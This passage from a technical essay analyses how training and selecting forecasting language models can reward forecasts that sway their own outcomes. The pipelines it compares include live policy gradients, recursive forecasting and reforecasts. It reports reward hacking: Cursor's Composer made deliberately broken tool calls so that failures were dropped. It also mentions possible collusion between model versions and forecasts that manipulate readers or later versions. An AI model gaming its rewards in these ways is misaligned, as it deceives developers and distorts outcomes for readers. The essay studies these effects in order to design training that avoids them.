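| Issuing version | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Current version, given its predecessor's score | +0.08 | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| Current version, rescored on recorded outcomes | +0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Recipe that produced both versions | +0.1 | −0.2, plus effects on later questions | −0.1, plus those effects |

#### The issuing version

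Crediting a score to the version that made the forecast rewards that version's influence in full, however late the question resolves, as long as the developer has kept the checkpoint and can return to it. If one version forecasts 0.3 and another forecasts 0.4, each publishing on its own set of similar questions, the 0.3 version is less accurate but has the better expected score (−0.23 against −0.24). With 320 independent questions each, about one day's supply in FutureWorld, the 0.3 version would score higher roughly 80% of the time, so selection can favor it even when the difference is too small to pass a significance test.

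#### The current version

A developer might instead credit the version now in use with the average score of all forecasts that resolved this week, even though that version made none of them. If its forecasts were unrelated to its predecessor's, selection would be random and would reward neither accuracy nor influence.

But versions inherit parameters, so a version with unusually low forecasts probably had a predecessor with low forecasts. The table is based on the assumption that a difference of 0.1 between current versions goes with an average difference of 0.08 between their predecessors, so the current version receives 80% of both kinds of credit. The same correlation produced cooperation at an interval of 1, but here it is between versions. As the version gap grows, the correlation weakens, and so does the reward for accuracy.

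If the current candidates are instead run on the stored questions, they are all scored against the same recorded outcomes, so none gains an advantage because the event was predictable. Selection favours the candidate closest to f(p_old), the outcome probability that the old forecast produced. If the published forecast was 0.4, the penalized run from the start of this section would score −0.28 and the unpenalized run −0.24, which reverses the choice made on live scores.

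Rescoring, however, still includes the earlier forecast's effect on the outcome. After a published forecast of 0.8, for example, it favours a candidate that forecasts 0.6. The candidates must also be scored on the same outcomes. If the developer tests each one only on questions that its own predecessors influenced, a line of versions can again score better because it made its questions predictable.

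#### The recipe

A recipe can gain from influence that none of its versions would be rewarded for individually. In the two-round example of Tsoy and colleagues, raising the first forecast above the accurate 60% makes the second event more predictable. Selecting recipes on both scores rewards raising the first forecast, even though scoring each forecast separately does not.

Krueger and colleagues used a form of population-based training that ranked learners on the last step alone. Similarly, selecting recipes on the second score alone would make 100% the best first forecast. Forecasting 100% raises the second event's probability from 60% to 80%, which improves the second score from −0.24 to −0.16, and the large loss in the first round no longer counts.

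Context swapping could remove this kind of advantage if a different recipe took over the readers after the first round, but it cannot remove a forecast's influence on its own outcome. In the tests by Krueger and colleagues, the loss from cooperating came immediately and the benefit came a step later, so moving the learner separated them. A single forecast's score combines its accuracy and its influence, so sending that score to another version redirects both.

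### How strong the selection is

*Scheming AIs* (2023) describes a hypothetical in which 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, with updates along the way, and the developer keeps the agent that does best in the last game. This selection process can favour agents that use earlier games to prepare for later ones. It also says that outer selection loops like this may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent. Choosing one agent out of 1,000 conveys at most about ten bits of information, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter many times.

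A later language-model experiment illustrates how differently the two processes can act. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes training that gives each response the average points its action would earn against the other responses in its group. After training, the model was more favourable to causal decision theory, which judges an action only by its effects and so recommends defecting against a copy.

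In this game, two cooperators get one point each and two defectors get nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets two points and the cooperator loses one. Defecting therefore earns one point more than cooperating, whatever share of the group cooperates, and the gradient favours it. But the group's average score equals the share that cooperates, so a developer who selected whole checkpoints by that average would favour cooperation, as population-based training did in the earlier test.

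Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that a model seeking reward within an episode would inherit causal decision theory from the training algorithm. It is less sure that this holds for models that care about every pressure affecting which behaviour survives. The developer's choice between checkpoints is one such pressure. Redwood Research has also proposed predicting a model's motivations from a causal graph of how a pattern of thinking leads to its own selection. For a forecaster, that graph would have to include the readers and the developer's choice of version, as well as the gradient updates.

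Even weak selection can decide the result when the gradients do not oppose it. Fitting outcomes does not, on average, move either of the two self-fulfilling forecasts, 0.5 and 0.9. But if one version forecasts 0.5, another forecasts 0.9, and each publishes on its own ten questions, the 0.9 version will have the higher average score about 93% of the time.

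## How training pipelines shorten, freeze or avoid the gap

A developer can design training to keep the version gap small or to exclude old forecasts from the update. But a smaller gap does not mean less influence credit, and in some designs removing the gap makes the credit reach the trained version more precisely.

The examples again use f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. For a forecast of 0.3, the accuracy term is +0.1 and the influence credit is −0.2. Calculations without a named source are original.

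### Training on questions that have already resolved

Most developers of forecasting models train on past questions. They store each question, its outcome, and the information available on some date before it resolved. During training, the current version makes a new forecast from that information and receives its score immediately. There is no version gap because the same version makes the forecast and learns from its score.

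Turtel and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and, in a second set of experiments, added 100,000 questions generated by a language model. They went through the questions in date order and used each one only once, because repeated passes led to severe overfitting. On 1,265 later questions, their best system had a better Brier score than OpenAI's o1 (0.202) but a worse one than Polymarket's own prices (0.151).

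In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on only 5,120 generated questions, rewarding it with the logarithmic score. A separate, frozen model looked up the outcomes without seeing the forecasts. The trained model beat a 235-billion-parameter model from the same family that had not had this training. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses the same set-up.

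More recent recipes include the search for evidence in training. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a model search a news archive that ended on the forecast date. They asked about each event on several dates, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks. Using all the dates instead of one per event improved the Brier score on later questions from 0.668 to 0.626. The improvement was largest, at 0.072, for forecasts made more than 14 days before the outcome, for which live training has to wait longest.

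Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* provides code for a smaller run, with 1,024 training questions and no search. The run makes two passes over the questions, and most of the improvement comes in the first.

| Recipe | Training data | Test questions | Brier score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 14B model | 110,000 questions | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 and 0.190 |
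| *Future-as-Label*, 32B model | 5,120 questions | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 and 0.179 |
| *AlphaBet*, 106B model | 1,028 events on 3,965 dates | 230 events on 797 dates | 0.731 and 0.626 |
| *Forecasting with RL*, 27B model | 1,024 questions | 256 market questions | 0.200 and 0.171 |

The rows use different questions, so their scores can't be used to rank the recipes. The *AlphaBet* scores are also on a different scale because they sum the squared errors over all answer options. A forecaster that gave every option the same probability would score 0.771 in *AlphaBet*.

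None of these methods gives the current version credit for influencing the outcome, even with a policy gradient, because the event was over before that version made its forecast. The probability of the outcome is therefore the same for every sampled forecast. *Future-as-Label* describes the outcomes as independent of the model and does not evaluate feedback from deployment.

That independence can fail if an earlier version published forecasts on the same questions. Suppose a news site published the earlier version's forecast of 0.8 last spring, and the developer now trains the next version on those questions. The outcomes have probability 0.6, and the update contains the inherited shift, as it does when the model is trained directly on outcomes. The archive may also contain articles that quote the old forecast. The new version will not have that clue when it issues the first forecast on a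 new question.

The approach also restricts the choice of questions. A model can recall an outcome that appeared in its training text, so the questions have to resolve after its knowledge cutoff. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that newer models therefore have fewer usable questions, all from a short period. A model trained on economic indicators from a boom, for example, may do badly in a recession.

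Information can also leak from one training question to another. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a model that learns who won an election and is then asked who will win the primaries. Sorting the questions by date helps, but it does not reproduce forecasting far ahead. A model trained on Monday's outcomes has more recent information for Tuesday's questions than a deployed model would have for a question about next year.

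### Keeping one version in service

A developer can learn from live forecasts without a gap by keeping the version that made them in service until their questions resolve, then updating it. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compared two release schedules. With greedy deployment, the developer updates the model after every outcome and releases it immediately. With lazy deployment, the developer makes many updates on data gathered under one released model before releasing the next.

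Greedy and lazy deployment both fit outcomes, and both converge to the stable model under the same condition as repeated refitting. For a single question, that condition is that the slope of f is below 1 in absolute value. After k releases, the average squared distance from the stable model shrinks in proportion to 1/k with greedy deployment and 1/k^α with lazy deployment. The developer can choose any positive α, but has to collect about k^(1.1α) outcomes before the next release.

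Lazy deployment therefore needs fewer releases but more data. To bring the average squared distance down to δ, greedy deployment needs on the order of 1/δ outcomes and 1/δ releases. Lazy deployment needs about (1/δ)^(1+1/α) outcomes and (1/δ)^(1/α) releases. For δ = 0.01 and α = 2, ignoring constants, greedy deployment needs 100 outcomes and 100 releases, while lazy deployment needs 1,000 outcomes and 10 releases.

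Whether greedy or lazy deployment works better depends on how strongly people respond. For large k, the bound for greedy deployment is proportional to 1/(1 − ε)², where ε is the steepest slope of f. Compared with no influence, the bound is four times as large at a slope of 0.5 and a hundred times as large at 0.9. In the simulations of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, greedy deployment did better when influence was weak and lazy deployment did better when it was strong. Lazy deployment also did clearly better in a credit-scoring simulation where the response was far too strong for the convergence guarantee to apply.

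These results assume that each outcome arrives before the next update. When outcomes arrive more slowly, greedy deployment brings back the version gap, because some forecasts are still unresolved at every release. Lazy deployment has the same problem unless the developer waits for the outstanding outcomes before releasing, since forecasts issued the day before a release are still unresolved on release day.

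Suppose every question takes h days to resolve. The developer collects a version's forecasts for L days, then keeps that version in service for another h days until the last of those forecasts resolves. The developer therefore updates every L + h days and uses a share L/(L + h) of all forecasts. With 30-day questions and L = 30, the developer updates every 60 days and uses half the forecasts. With L = 90, the share rises to three quarters, but updates come only every 120 days. Forecasts made during the final h days can train a later version if the developer accepts a gap for them.

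A policy gradient still includes influence credit when the version is frozen. The issuing version receives exactly its own credit, which is −0.2 at a forecast of 0.3, with no need for importance weights. If the developer takes many training steps on the collected data, a small gap still opens because the copy in training diverges from the version in service.

Credit for influencing the outcome does not always distort the forecast. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give the example of predicting how long a drive will take. A prediction of a long drive keeps some people off the road, which shortens the drive. The stable prediction also scores best in this example, because the prediction shifts the duration without making it any easier to predict. For a yes-or-no event with probability q, changing q also changes the uncertainty, q(1 − q), so influencing the outcome can improve the forecaster's score.

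### Frequent releases and fast feedback

The opposite approach keeps the version gap very small by releasing new versions often and using feedback that arrives quickly. FutureWorld's daily loop is an example in forecasting. The best-documented commercial examples come from Cursor, which makes a code editor.

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains the model with a policy gradient on users' reactions. In a simplified version of the reward, the model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. Showing a suggestion therefore has a higher expected reward than showing nothing if users accept it more than 25% of the time.

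The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Jain says the cycle is short because the policy gradient theorem holds only for samples from the version being trained. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks. Cursor can release an improved version every five hours, and user feedback usually arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. In a live comparison, 2.28% more of the edits stayed in users' code and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

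Almost all the credit for influencing the outcome reaches the model in such a loop, and Cursor has good reason to want this. A suggested edit is a prediction that changes what the programmer does. Suppose 20% of programmers would have written a certain line anyway, but 30% accept it when they see it. Under Jain's simplified reward, the average reward for showing the line is 0.75 × 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.7 = +0.05. With an acceptance rate of 20%, it would be −0.05. The model learns to show the line only because showing it changes what people do. A useful suggestion and a merely persuasive one get the same reward if users accept both.

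The credit covers only effects that appear before the feedback arrives. If acceptance is measured right away, a line that a user accepts now and deletes next week counts as a success. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, the documentation of a training framework, describes an example with a 10-second limit, after which a suggestion the user has not accepted counts as rejected. On a news site, a one-day limit would reward a forecast that set off bank withdrawals by the next morning, but not one that weakened trust and led to a run a month later. As with age limits, questions that take longer to resolve would drop out of training.

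Dropping examples from training can also give a model an incentive to get its failures dropped. Cursor at first discarded responses in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In a forecasting system that drops unresolved questions, a model could similarly avoid negative reward by publishing forecasts that make their questions harder to resolve, if its forecasts had any influence over that.

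Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to slow down, because coding agents will work for hours before a user checks the result. If the wait grows longer than the five-hour cycle, feedback will start to arrive after the next version has been deployed. They warn that training on data from older versions would be harder and raise the risk of over-optimizing the reward.

### Replacing the outcome with a later forecast

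If the outcome is months away, the developer can score a forecast against a later forecast instead. Arun's post *Recursive forecasting* (Redwood Research, April 2026) proposes a chain of such scores for models that care only about rewards they receive soon after answering. Such a model might give polished but careless answers to questions about the distant future, because in training its reward on those questions depended on an immediate judgement of quality.

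For an election on 7 November, the chain runs like this:

1. On 7 August, the model predicts what it will say on 7 September about its October forecast.
2. On 7 September, the model predicts its October forecast. The August answer receives its score from the September one.
3. On 7 October, the model forecasts the election, and the September answer receives its score.
4. On 7 November, the result determines the score of the October forecast.

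Each answer is scored within a month, even in August, when the election is three months away. This shortens the version gap for each answer. The last step must use the real outcome, because otherwise the answers would only have to agree with one another.

Arun compares the proposal with temporal-difference learning, a family of methods that estimate the future reward from each situation. The basic update is

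V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

V(s) is the estimate in the current situation, V(s′) is the estimate one step later, r is any reward received in between, γ is the discount on future rewards and α is the learning rate. In the election example, r is 0 and γ is 1 until the last step, so the update moves each forecast towards the next one. Temporal-difference learning is meant to improve a model's predictions, whereas recursive forecasting is mainly meant to get a capable model to try.

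Lee and colleagues suggested a related training method that uses a later market price, or the model's own later prediction, as the label for an earlier forecast. This also works for questions with no clear resolution, provided the later prediction is accurate enough. A later forecast can be a less noisy label than the outcome. If an event has probability 0.35, its outcome has a variance of 0.23, while an accurate later forecast that resolves a quarter of that uncertainty has a variance of only 0.06.

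#### Does influencing the later forecast pay?

Suppose a site publishes the early forecast p, which gives the event probability q = f(p). A later version then makes an accurate forecast that takes both this influence and any new information into account. Let λ be the share of the uncertainty that the new information removes. It is 0 if nothing happens between the two forecasts and 1 if the outcome is already known by the second. If the early forecast's reward is the negative squared difference between the two forecasts, it averages

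−(p − q)² − λq(1 − q).

The second term is the ordinary penalty for uncertainty, reduced by the factor λ. If λ does not depend on p, the influence credit is

f′(p)[2(p − q) + λ(2q − 1)].

| λ | Accuracy term at p = 0.3 | Influence credit | Sum | Best-scoring early forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.1 | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | +0.1 | −0.0875 | +0.0125 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | −0.125 | −0.025 | 0.20 |
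| 1 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |

With no new information, the best early forecast is the accurate one, 0.4. Short steps in the chain make λ small, which weakens the incentive to make the event predictable. But the final forecast still has λ = 1 and receives full influence credit. It is also made closest to the event, when readers usually have the least time to react.

These figures apply to a policy gradient. The temporal-difference update treats the later forecast as a constant, so it contains only the accuracy term, which is +0.1 in every row.

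The choice of score also affects the influence credit. If the reward is the expected Brier or logarithmic score, with the later forecast used as the outcome's probability, it again includes the full penalty for uncertainty. The influence credit is then the same as with λ = 1 under the Brier score, even without new information.

The early forecast can also influence the later forecast without affecting the event. Suppose the event has probability 0.4 whatever the site publishes, and the early forecast is 0.6. If the later version gives the early forecast no weight and forecasts 0.4, the early forecast's squared-error loss is 0.04. If the later version gives the early forecast a weight of 0.8 and its own estimate of 0.4 a weight of 0.2, it forecasts 0.56, and the loss falls to 0.0016.

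The early forecast can thus score well without being accurate if its argument persuades the later version to agree. The later version is penalized when the event resolves, because its own forecast is wrong by 0.16. Training on that loss should teach it to rely less on old forecasts, but until then the early version benefits from an error for which the later version is penalized. Hiding the old forecast from the later version would help, unless the forecast also appears in news the later version can read. Scoring against a market price has the same weakness if traders copy the forecast.

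Training or selecting models on the total reward of a whole chain would create a different problem, because it would reward them for reacting too little to news. Suppose the first forecast is 0.5 and news then shows that the event is certain. The first forecast is scored against the second, and the second against the outcome. An honest second forecast of 1 gives squared errors of 0.25 and 0, for a total of 0.25. A second forecast of 0.75 gives 0.0625 twice, for a total of 0.125. Scoring each forecast separately avoids this problem.

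*AlphaBet* keeps the scores separate in this way, although it scores every forecast on the final outcome. In one variant, the model carried a notebook from each forecast date to the next. This variant did slightly worse than the one without memory, with a Brier score of 0.630 against 0.626. Ye and colleagues suggest that this may be because notes that helped later forecasts received no credit.

A model can also use its later forecasts without any numerical reward. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, Milkyway, that returns to open questions and compares its new notes with its old ones. It then edits a short set of written instructions, for example about which sources to check. The weights stay the same, so no gradient carries credit for influencing the outcome. When the question resolves, the agent uses the outcome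 to check the edits.

Arun recommends recursive forecasting only where the forecast does not substantially affect the outcome. In one of the post's examples, AI companies ask a model whether their competitors will stay cautious. The model forecasts a race, each company reads the forecast and speeds up, and the forecast comes true. Arun also says a model might collude with its later instances to make rewards easier to get, but is unsure how serious this is. A model that only answers the same question repeatedly has little power over the world, though an influential forecaster would have more.

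### Rerunning a new version on old cases

After changing its forecasting model, a weather service can run the new version on the recorded starting conditions of past dates and compare the results with the weather that followed. Meteorologists call these reruns reforecasts. The service can use them to find systematic errors, such as forecasts that are too warm on winter nights, and correct the new version's live forecasts without waiting years for a track record.

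*Forecast-Dojo* (2026) is the nearest equivalent for language models. It replays old questions with the news that was available on each forecast date. It tested 12 model configurations on the same 230 events, with four attempts per date, and did not show the models the outcomes or the market's probabilities.

The method resembles training on past questions, but the developer does not have to change the new version's weights. A simple correction, such as adding a constant to its forecasts, may be enough. The correction contains no influence credit, because the new version had no part in the old outcomes, but it can still contain an inherited shift. Suppose the old version published 0.8 on a set of questions, the events happened 60% of the time, and the new version forecasts 0.3 on the same questions. The correction then adds 0.3, raising the new version's forecast to 0.6. But when the site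 publishes 0.6 instead of 0.8, the event's probability falls to 0.5, so the corrected forecast is too high by 0.1. Weather services do not have this problem, since a frost warning does not change the temperature.

A language model may also remember how an old question turned out. The base model for *AlphaBet* came out in July 2025, and Ye and colleagues used only later events. If a replacement were trained on text up to mid-2026, most of those events would be useless for reforecasts. Developers therefore need new questions with almost every new base model, which is also when they most need a long record for comparison.

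### Logging enough to choose later

A developer who has not chosen an update rule can store the data each rule would need. The question, evidence and outcome are enough to train a model to predict the outcome or to have a new version answer the question again. Computing importance weights also requires the full text of the original response and the probability the model gave each token when it wrote it. Computing the gradient for the version that made the forecast requires that version's parameters.

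Token probabilities take little space. FutureWorld makes 2,000 attempts a day. If each attempt has 2,000 tokens and each probability takes four bytes, a day's probabilities fill 16 megabytes. The weights of a 14-billion-parameter model, at two bytes each, fill 28 gigabytes, so keeping every daily version for a year takes about 10 terabytes. A company can afford that much storage, but it costs much more than storing the probabilities.

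The log should also record which forecasts the site published, when it published them and what later versions said. Without these records, nobody can separate published samples from private ones or estimate the inherited shift. The data set that Turtel and colleagues released with their 2025 paper contains the test questions, headlines, reasoning, forecasts and outcomes. Another model can be run on the same questions, but the data set's description lists no token probabilities.

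The choice of rule, not logging itself, creates or removes influence credit. A developer who chooses the rule by live scores adds further influence credit, as with any other selection between recipes. The developer can avoid this by choosing the rule in advance or by comparing the resulting versions on the same recorded outcomes.

### The six approaches compared

| Approach | What the developer stores | What the update changes | Main cost | Influence credit |
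|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on past questions | Questions, dated evidence, outcomes | The current version, using its own new forecasts | Few usable questions after the knowledge cutoff; leaks | None, but an inherited shift if a predecessor published |
| Keep one version in service | Its forecasts and their outcomes | The issuing version, after its questions resolve | Slow releases; some forecasts go unused | None with outcome fitting, full with a policy gradient |
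| Release often, use fast feedback | Recent outputs and reactions | The version in service or a close successor | No learning from slow outcomes | Nearly full with a policy gradient, for effects within the time limit |
| Score against a later forecast | The chain of forecasts and the final outcome | The version that made the earlier forecast, or a close successor | Errors in later forecasts; copying between forecasts | None with temporal-difference updates; with a policy gradient, usually partial for early forecasts and full for the last |
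| Rerun the new version on old cases | Questions, dated evidence, outcomes | A correction to the new version's forecasts | New questions needed for each base model | None, but an inherited shift if a predecessor published |
| Log everything and choose later | Versions, inputs, responses, token probabilities, publication record, outcomes | Any later version | Storage, mostly for old weights | Depends on the rule and on how the developer chooses it |
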